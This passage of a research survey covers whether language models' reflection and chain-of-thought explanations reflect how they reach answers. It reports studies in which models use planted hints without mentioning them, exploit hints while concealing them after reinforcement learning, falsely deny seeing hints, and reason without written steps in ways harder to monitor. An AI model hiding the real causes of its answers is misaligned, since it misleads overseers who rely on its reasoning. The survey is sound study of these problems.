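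Training a model to correct itself also requires some existing reasoning ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not produce self-correction in Korean when the models were weak at reasoning in that language.

These results are weaker evidence that self-correction emerges without direct training, since the researchers chose examples and rewards to produce it. Chen and colleagues found that training only on checking also improved solving, which is closer to emergence in this sense if the improvement holds up against a stronger baseline. Reflection that appears when training rewards only the final answer is a more direct test.

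## Reflection inside the reasoning of current models

A reasoning model can draft, critique and revise its work in a single chain of thought, whereas Self-Refine spread these steps over several calls. But researchers can no longer simply compare a first answer with a second, because nothing marks where one ends and the other begins.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for

The best-known evidence that reflection can arise without direct training comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this model in *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and published in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Developers often fine-tune a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek went straight to reinforcement learning because it suspected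 that human examples would limit how the model reasoned.

The prompt told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards, in separate marked sections. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. Nothing in it depended on whether the model checked its work. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared them with one another. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for response *i*, its advantage is

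$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Reflection can therefore become more common if responses that contain it are correct more often than other responses to the same question.

Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and responses became much longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that often signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and their count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

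The paper's "aha moment" occurred while an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree equation and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation. DeepSeek presents such behaviour as "self-evolution", in which a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies by itself. But the published excerpt is weak evidence of self-correction. The model identifies no error and starts its new attempt with the same squaring step, and the excerpt ends before it reaches an answer.

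The growth in reflective words is also hard to interpret, because longer responses have room for more of every word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after it, an eightfold increase. If the responses in which DeepSeek counted reflective words grew as much, those words were no more frequent per page at the end of training than at the start. The spike in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, at step 8,200.

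Some of the extra length may be unrelated to reflection. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO divides each response's effect on training by the response's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens does, so training discourages long wrong answers less. When they removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer.

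DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for general use, is not a test of spontaneous reflection, because DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. DeepSeek did this because R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If base models already reflect, reinforcement learning may only make the behaviour more common. Liu and colleagues tested six base models, including the one R1-Zero was trained from, on the same 500 questions. To detect reflection, they combined a keyword search with judgements from GPT-4o-mini, because each method alone produced false positives. Nearly all the models reflected at least sometimes. R1-Zero's base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," in a response about Pascal's triangle, but R1-Zero itself reflected more often.

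Other researchers have looked for reflection during pretraining, the initial training on large collections of text. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI gave models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and tested whether they could still solve the task. It found reflection consistently during pretraining, both on a model's own reasoning and on other reasoning in the prompt. When the prompt ended with "Wait,", a model could respond that it had made a mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found reflection in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, though much less often than in a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output.

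How much a base model reflects may affect how much reinforcement learning can improve it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after the same training Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did.

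Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before repeating the reinforcement learning, and it matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the same behaviours. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left accuracy at about 30–35%, so extra length alone does not explain the gain. The experiment covers only two small models and one game, but it shows that the results of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on behaviours the model already has.

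### Where models get the word "wait"

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), the most detailed study of this history, followed the word "wait" through the training of open models. It included 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that almost never used the word. Their accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still used "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens.

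The table gives examples of different kinds of training. OLMo-3's developers released versions of the model from every stage of training. Its mid-training, a later part of pretraining that uses more selective data, included written-out reasoning.

| Model | Type of training | MATH accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
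| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Reinforcement learning | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

General-Reasoner was the only exception among the 18. The other rows suggest that models usually learn the word from examples, and that reinforcement learning may then make it more common but can also remove it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions with sentences that began with "Wait", and it then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word never appeared in three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

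These findings concern a single word, and a model can check its work without using it. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models used phrases such as "double-check" and "check again". The researchers left "wait" out of their keyword list because it produced too many false positives. The 18 models were also built on Qwen and Mistral bases of at most 32 billion parameters, so the results do not establish what happened in the much larger R1-Zero. But R1-Zero's own base model also showed reflection, and the combined evidence makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning created the behavior.

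### What a model gains by continuing after its first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and the study counted everything after the first such line as reflection. People checked 100 of the chains and accepted 94% of the marked answers.

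Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right, so it is not a recovery rate. Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, reflects once on each of the 100, and fixes two of its 20 errors. Then 2% of its reflections are corrective, but its recovery rate is 10%.

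A more serious limitation is that the method does not count corrections made before the first answer. If a model fixes a bad step and then states its first answer, the benefit counts towards first-answer accuracy. On harder benchmarks such as AIME, the first answer came later in the chain, which left more room for such corrections. The results are good evidence that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but they don't show whether earlier reflection is useful.

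Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on correct chains of thought, cut off at points ranging from the first answer to the sixth. All the training sets had the same number of tokens. Training on chains with six answers gave about 4 points more accuracy than training on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, so most of the benefit appeared before any revision, as in the experiments that trained models to correct themselves. The researchers suggest that chains with more reflection expose a model to more ways of solving each problem.

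Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) reduced this repetition directly in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They found that reflections that merely affirm earlier steps tend to begin with words to which the model gave a lower probability. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened the outputs of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with almost no change in accuracy.

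The kind of reflection may matter more than the amount. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, classified 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Most reflection was a search for errors. The model identified the cause of a failure or changed its strategy much less often. In one of these rarer cases, it noticed that it had calculated an area of 288 for part of a triangle whose total area was 81. It worked out that the coordinates it had used were only for drawing the diagram, and started over.

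When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after its first answer, it corrected five wrong answers, but only in their formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none of its errors and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues then took 62 uncorrected errors from the two models, cut off the reasoning after the wrong answer, and prompted the model to explain the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases.

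This suggests that the models could solve many of these problems, but not that the richer reflection helped, because the experiment did not compare it with an ordinary fresh attempt. The researchers also used the answer key to select errors, so the experiment could not show how often the prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, checked itself more effectively without this intervention.

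### Why responses with reflection can be less accurate

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a clearer change than an added check. They used GPT-4o to identify points where a model abandoned one strategy for another. Their million or so chains of thought came mainly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, at different stages of reinforcement learning. The tasks were MATH problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid.

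Only 6.3% of the chains contained such a shift. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.6% of chains with a shift and 16.4% of chains without one. This comparison is misleading because it combines the three tasks, and shifts were most common in Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without them.

Difficulty also varies within a task, and models may reconsider more on problems they are likely to get wrong anyway. On MATH, responses with a shift were 18 points less accurate, but the gap fell to about 8 points once the researchers controlled for the problem and the sampling temperature. On crosswords, the same adjustment left no significant difference. In their study of R1-Zero, Liu and colleagues compared 100 responses to each question and found that reflective responses were no more accurate than the others on nearly half the questions.

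Even comparing responses to the same problem cannot show that reflection causes errors, because errors can also prompt reflection. Reflective responses could therefore be less accurate on average even if each reflection improved the model's chances of answering correctly.

Results from the small models are also a poor guide to how stronger ones behave. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved only from 31% to 35% on MATH during training. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, but in their setup it solved about half of the 500 MATH problems, whereas DeepSeek reported 97.3%.

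In a second experiment, prompting Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider raised its MATH accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. The paper's counts imply that the model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed nearly the same share of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, reconsidering helps only if accuracy starts below about 51%. The gain is therefore compatible with the losses seen in stronger models in earlier experiments.

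The labels are another source of error, because researchers often use a language model to decide what counts as a revision. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3. The share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning according to the experts' labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one language model's labels of the same sentences.

### Planting an error in the reasoning

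Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inserting an error themselves and seeing whether the model recovers. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a number, operation or phrase. The first model continued as if it had written the altered text, without being prompted to check it.

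In one problem, the overtime rate is 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text said 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate. The table shows the final percentage accuracy for five of the seven models.

| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH, no planted error | MATH, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
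| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

The two reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, recovered best from planted errors, although R1 is also by far the largest model. Llama and Qwen recovered fairly often without reasoning training, which supports the view that this training strengthens an existing ability. QwQ's ability to recover depended on the style of the text. When another model had written the opening, QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K after a planted error fell to 24.0%, while R1's was 87.0%.

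Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be unusually easy to notice, so high recovery from them is compatible with Kang's finding that models rarely overturn their own finished answers.

A right final answer also does not prove that the model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes explicit correction from "silent bypass", in which the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In the remaining cases, the error leads to a wrong answer. Models explicitly corrected the error in 27% of the continuations.

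To find out whether reflection responds to errors at all, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic mistake, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it followed 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before, the figures had been 47.1% and 19.9%. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

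$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and zero means no separation. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The word had become a better sign of an error, although the model also wrote it more often after correct steps. This is some of the best evidence that reflection is more than a habit of style, at least for simple arithmetic errors. As with the added "Wait" in Tsui's experiments, however, it does not show that the model will find mistakes it has made naturally.

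### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

A model may also notice a problem and still fail to solve it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined this in eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, using 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words through pictures, letters and their positions. For instance, "stand" written above "I" can mean "I understand". Solvers often have to reinterpret a clue, and the models reconsidered much more often on these puzzles than on MATH problems.

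The researchers tracked each model's current answer, the clues it had used and whether those clues supported the answer. When a chain of reasoning contained both a first and a final answer, final answers were more accurate than first answers for every model, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and replaced 5.9% of its right ones with wrong answers, so its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.4%. Reflection after a first answer can therefore help more than the mathematics results suggest.

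But in 33% to 67% of the chains where a model noticed a conflict, depending on the model, it made no effective revision afterwards. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro, a model from ByteDance, failed to keep 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found. Not all of these improvements were right answers, because a better use of the clues also counted.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the earlier reasoning was holding the models back. They took cases where a model had noticed a conflict but still had a wrong answer, and let it continue with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 56.7% of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning and 25.0% without it, but the share of right answers rose only from 10.0% to 18.3%. Qwen 3.8 Max showed the same pattern. Removing the earlier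 reasoning also led to more errors where the original answer had been right.

Qwen 3.7 Plus also sometimes failed to select a right answer it had produced. When it made three separate attempts without its earlier reasoning, at least one was right in 16 of the 60 cases, but the model selected the right answer in only 10 of those 16.

Comparisons between models are less reliable because some show much less of their reasoning than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle, while Kimi K3's averaged more than 19,000. A short trace may leave out corrections that happened elsewhere in the computation. Even a full chain can contain checking that a search for reflective words would miss. Late in the Countdown training by Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen stopped writing comments, such as noting that a result was too high, and tried one combination after another until it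 reached the target.

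## Whether explanations match how the answer was reached

A chain of thought can leave out factors that affected the answer and include reasons that had no effect on it. A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible, meaning coherent and factually sound, by reading it. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether it is faithful, meaning that it names what determined the answer. Whether writing the explanation makes the answer more accurate is a separate question.

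An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not often eat pork. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-4 then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there, so the explanation was a poor guide to how it answers such questions. A model's raw weights, by contrast, are a perfectly faithful account of its behaviour, but nobody can read them.

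An explanation's usefulness is also separate from whether it matches how the model reached its answer. GPT-3.5's critique of its gift-bag answer described the wrong error but still led to the right total. Studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) found that asking for an explanation can also make answers worse.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers already know about.

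1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose.
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Turpin and colleagues gave models hints, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers to the example questions. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned the hints.

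Reasoning models write much more, but they also often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. In 2025, by Young's account, Chen, Benton and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in exam and science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

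Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate of acknowledging hints varied much more widely, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Low acknowledgement is therefore not a fixed property of reasoning models. But the exact figures depend on how responses are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

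A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. The evidence for suppression is weak, because a final answer is usually a short summary of the reasoning. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

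### Leaving out a cause or misreporting it

An explanation can accurately describe part of the reasoning and still omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affected an answer. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought that ended in a switch to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

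They then sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the formatting or in metadata.

Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that the models often leave out a hint they could report. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would also reach about 89% with 16 independent samples, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user normally sees one explanation, so the rate for a single sample matters more in practice. In the 2025 study, the chains that omitted hints were longer, which also suggests that lack of space is not the main cause of the omissions.

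Their other experiment gives stronger support to the claim that these chains are more than decoration. Let *x* be the original question and *c* the chain written for it, and let *c*ₕ be a chain written after the hint that does not mention it. If *p*ₕ is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, the indirect effect of the hint is

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\bigr].$$

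Both terms use the question without the hint, so any difference must come from the chain. With the professor hint, the effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three question sets. The hint changed the model's argument, which then changed the answer. The chain therefore helped cause the answer, but it did not show why the model had argued for that option.

The language model used to check whether chains of thought mentioned the hint was unreliable. It found only 31% of the mentions the researchers marked by hand, and only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other faithfulness tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

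How much an omission from an explanation matters depends on what the reader needs. A teacher checking an argument may not care what prompted it, while someone auditing a medical system would want to know that an irrelevant opinion changed the diagnosis. A false denial is a clearer failure than an omission. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had influenced their answer.

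The hint test can show that an explanation leaves out a known influence, but not that the rest of the explanation is false. An explanation that mentions the hint may still describe its influence inaccurately. The test also works only when the hint changes the answer, which happens less often as models improve.

### Cutting or corrupting the chain of thought

Researchers can also change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

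The model's written calculation influenced its answer to one question, in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The researchers summarised each test by plotting how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the chain came before the cut or the mistake. The area above this curve is near 0 if changing the chain rarely changes the answer, and larger if the answer depends on the chain. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

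| Task | Area, chain cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on the three tasks where it mattered least. Greater reliance on the chain did not always come with a larger gain in accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest reliance, but its accuracy rose by only one point, while accuracy on HellaSwag fell by almost five.

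On the easy science questions, the model may have reached the answer before writing anything and then given its real reasons, so the early cuts do not show that it misdescribed its reasoning. A strong effect would not prove faithfulness either, because a chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit a hint the model used. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning.

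On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. But a model that already knows an answer will give it with or without a chain of thought, so how often answers change partly reflects ability. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) also questions whether a result from one family of models applies to others.

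The test with added mistakes can also mislead when used on current reasoning models, because a model that notices the mistake, corrects it in writing and returns to its original answer gets the same score as one that ignores its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most planted errors in the experiments on reflection, so the test could make it appear unfaithful.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computation but no written steps. Accuracy did not improve, so their model seems to have needed the content of the steps. Newer models can do more without written steps. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could reportedly solve competition problems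 that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

### Predicting answers to related questions

An explanation that gives the real reasons for an answer should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. In the experiment that included the BLT question, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, and people used GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's explanation to infer how that model would answer each one. The researchers excluded questions that the explanation did not settle and measured how often the remaining predictions were right.

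On yes-or-no questions, predictions of the model's answers based on its explanations were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations written after the answer did about as well as chains of thought written before it. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how accurate the predictions based on it were. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more faithful.

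The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because people might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured predictions both with and without explanations. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that explanations provide:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

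For example, if an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 10/30, or 33%.

The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The related cases came from the same real datasets and usually differed in at most two details, such as age or salary. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers.

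Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* makes a similar point about faithfulness tests in general, where variation between runs can make an explanation look false.

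A model's explanation might help only because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, which any capable model could supply. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
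| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit did not depend on access to the model's own reasoning. Researchers also test for privileged self-knowledge by planting internal states in models.

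Some explanations were seriously misleading despite the good average results. Between 5% and 15% led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve despite that principle. Explanations were least helpful on these moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, and most helpful on diabetes diagnosis, with 43%.

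People may use explanations differently than language models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and models before and after they saw an explanation, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design to compare ordinary explanations with lists of influential features.

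These positive findings are compatible with the low rates in the hint tests. An explanation of a diagnosis may correctly identify chest pain as important, and so help predict the model's other diagnoses, without mentioning that a professor's opinion changed the answer. Simulatability is the better guide to whether explanations are informative in ordinary use, at least for classification tasks like these. But a high average score does little to rule out a rare hidden influence, or one the model has an incentive to conceal.

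### Checking the words a model calls important

Some explanations make claims that researchers can check by editing the question. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested three kinds:

- The model lists the words it needs to reach its answer. The researchers remove those words, and the model should no longer be able to answer.
- The model removes the important words itself, with the same expected result.
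- The model makes a small edit that should change its answer. The researchers then check whether it does.

In one example, Llama-2-70B rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. When the researchers asked for a small edit to the CV that would change its decision, the model replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. They then gave it the edited CV in a new conversation, where it could not see the earlier request, and it accepted the candidate.

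Success depended on the model and the task. Llama-2-70B's edits worked reliably only when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. The words it listed as important passed the test only on two other tasks, one of which needed just a person's name and a location. Mistral 7B, although much smaller, was far better than the other models at finding the words that mattered in film reviews. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three kinds of explanation.

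A failed check shows that the claim was wrong, but another prompt might have produced a better one. Passing is also limited evidence. Adding a computer science degree to a CV could change the decision even if the model had originally rejected the candidate for lack of experience. A model that deleted an entire review would pass the redaction test without explaining anything, though Madsen and colleagues did not observe this. A model may also predict the effect of an edit from general knowledge of how people judge reviews or CVs, without any special knowledge of itself.

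### Explaining a known error

An accurate explanation of a mistake could help a model avoid repeating it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested this on arithmetic and logic questions, using eight small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After a wrong answer, the model received its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint to help it solve the problem without giving the answer away. It then tried the question again with the hint.

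The hints raised accuracy by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. The models retried only their wrong answers, and some of these retries would have succeeded without a hint, so the hints may have helped even less. Reasoning models gained no more than the others.

Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many were repetitive or included unrelated statements, while some short, specific hints led to the right answer. Hard problems might cause both long hints and failed attempts, so the researchers compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand and saw the same pattern. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied hint length directly would provide.

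Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails to write a useful hint when shown the correct answer is unlikely to correct itself without that answer. But writing a useful hint without revealing the answer is a different skill from correcting a solution. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, fixed errors that it failed to recognise. Their result is better evidence that small models explain their errors poorly than that explanations cannot help. PaLM 2 corrected more of its puzzle solutions when researchers told it where the first mistake was.

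Larger models can describe their mistakes more convincingly. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. After each attempt, Lee revealed the right matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

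DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. In one, for example, it wrote that it had treated enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. But in the basic version of the task, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models, 23%, compared with 33% for random matching, and the highest average confidence, 88%. Claude Fable 5 scored 94% with an average confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 explanations.

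Part of this pattern could arise because a model that makes more mistakes has more to explain. But error rates cannot account for all of it, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek (25%) and mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations. The count also comes from a word search, which cannot show whether a model was blaming itself.

Lee concludes that such explanations are closer to plausible writing than to a record of how the model judged the texts. The experiment does not establish this, because DeepSeek may well have relied on the stereotypes it described. It does show that, at least for these three texts, a fluent and possibly accurate diagnosis was not a sign of good judgement.

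The study also could not show whether the diagnosis helped, since each session started without any memory of the others. Lee suggests reordering the answers and asking the model to match them again in the same conversation. That would need new texts, because the model would already have seen the right matches for these three.

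## What models can report about their internal states and failures

Scientific American reports that when Claude was asked how it had solved an equation, it gave a textbook explanation that did not match its inner workings. If Claude had used the textbook method, the same explanation would have been accurate, but it could still have come from general knowledge of equations. An accurate self-report is therefore weak evidence of self-access when an outside observer could have guessed it. The experiments with swapped explanations had the same problem, since another model's explanation helped observers almost as much as the model's own.

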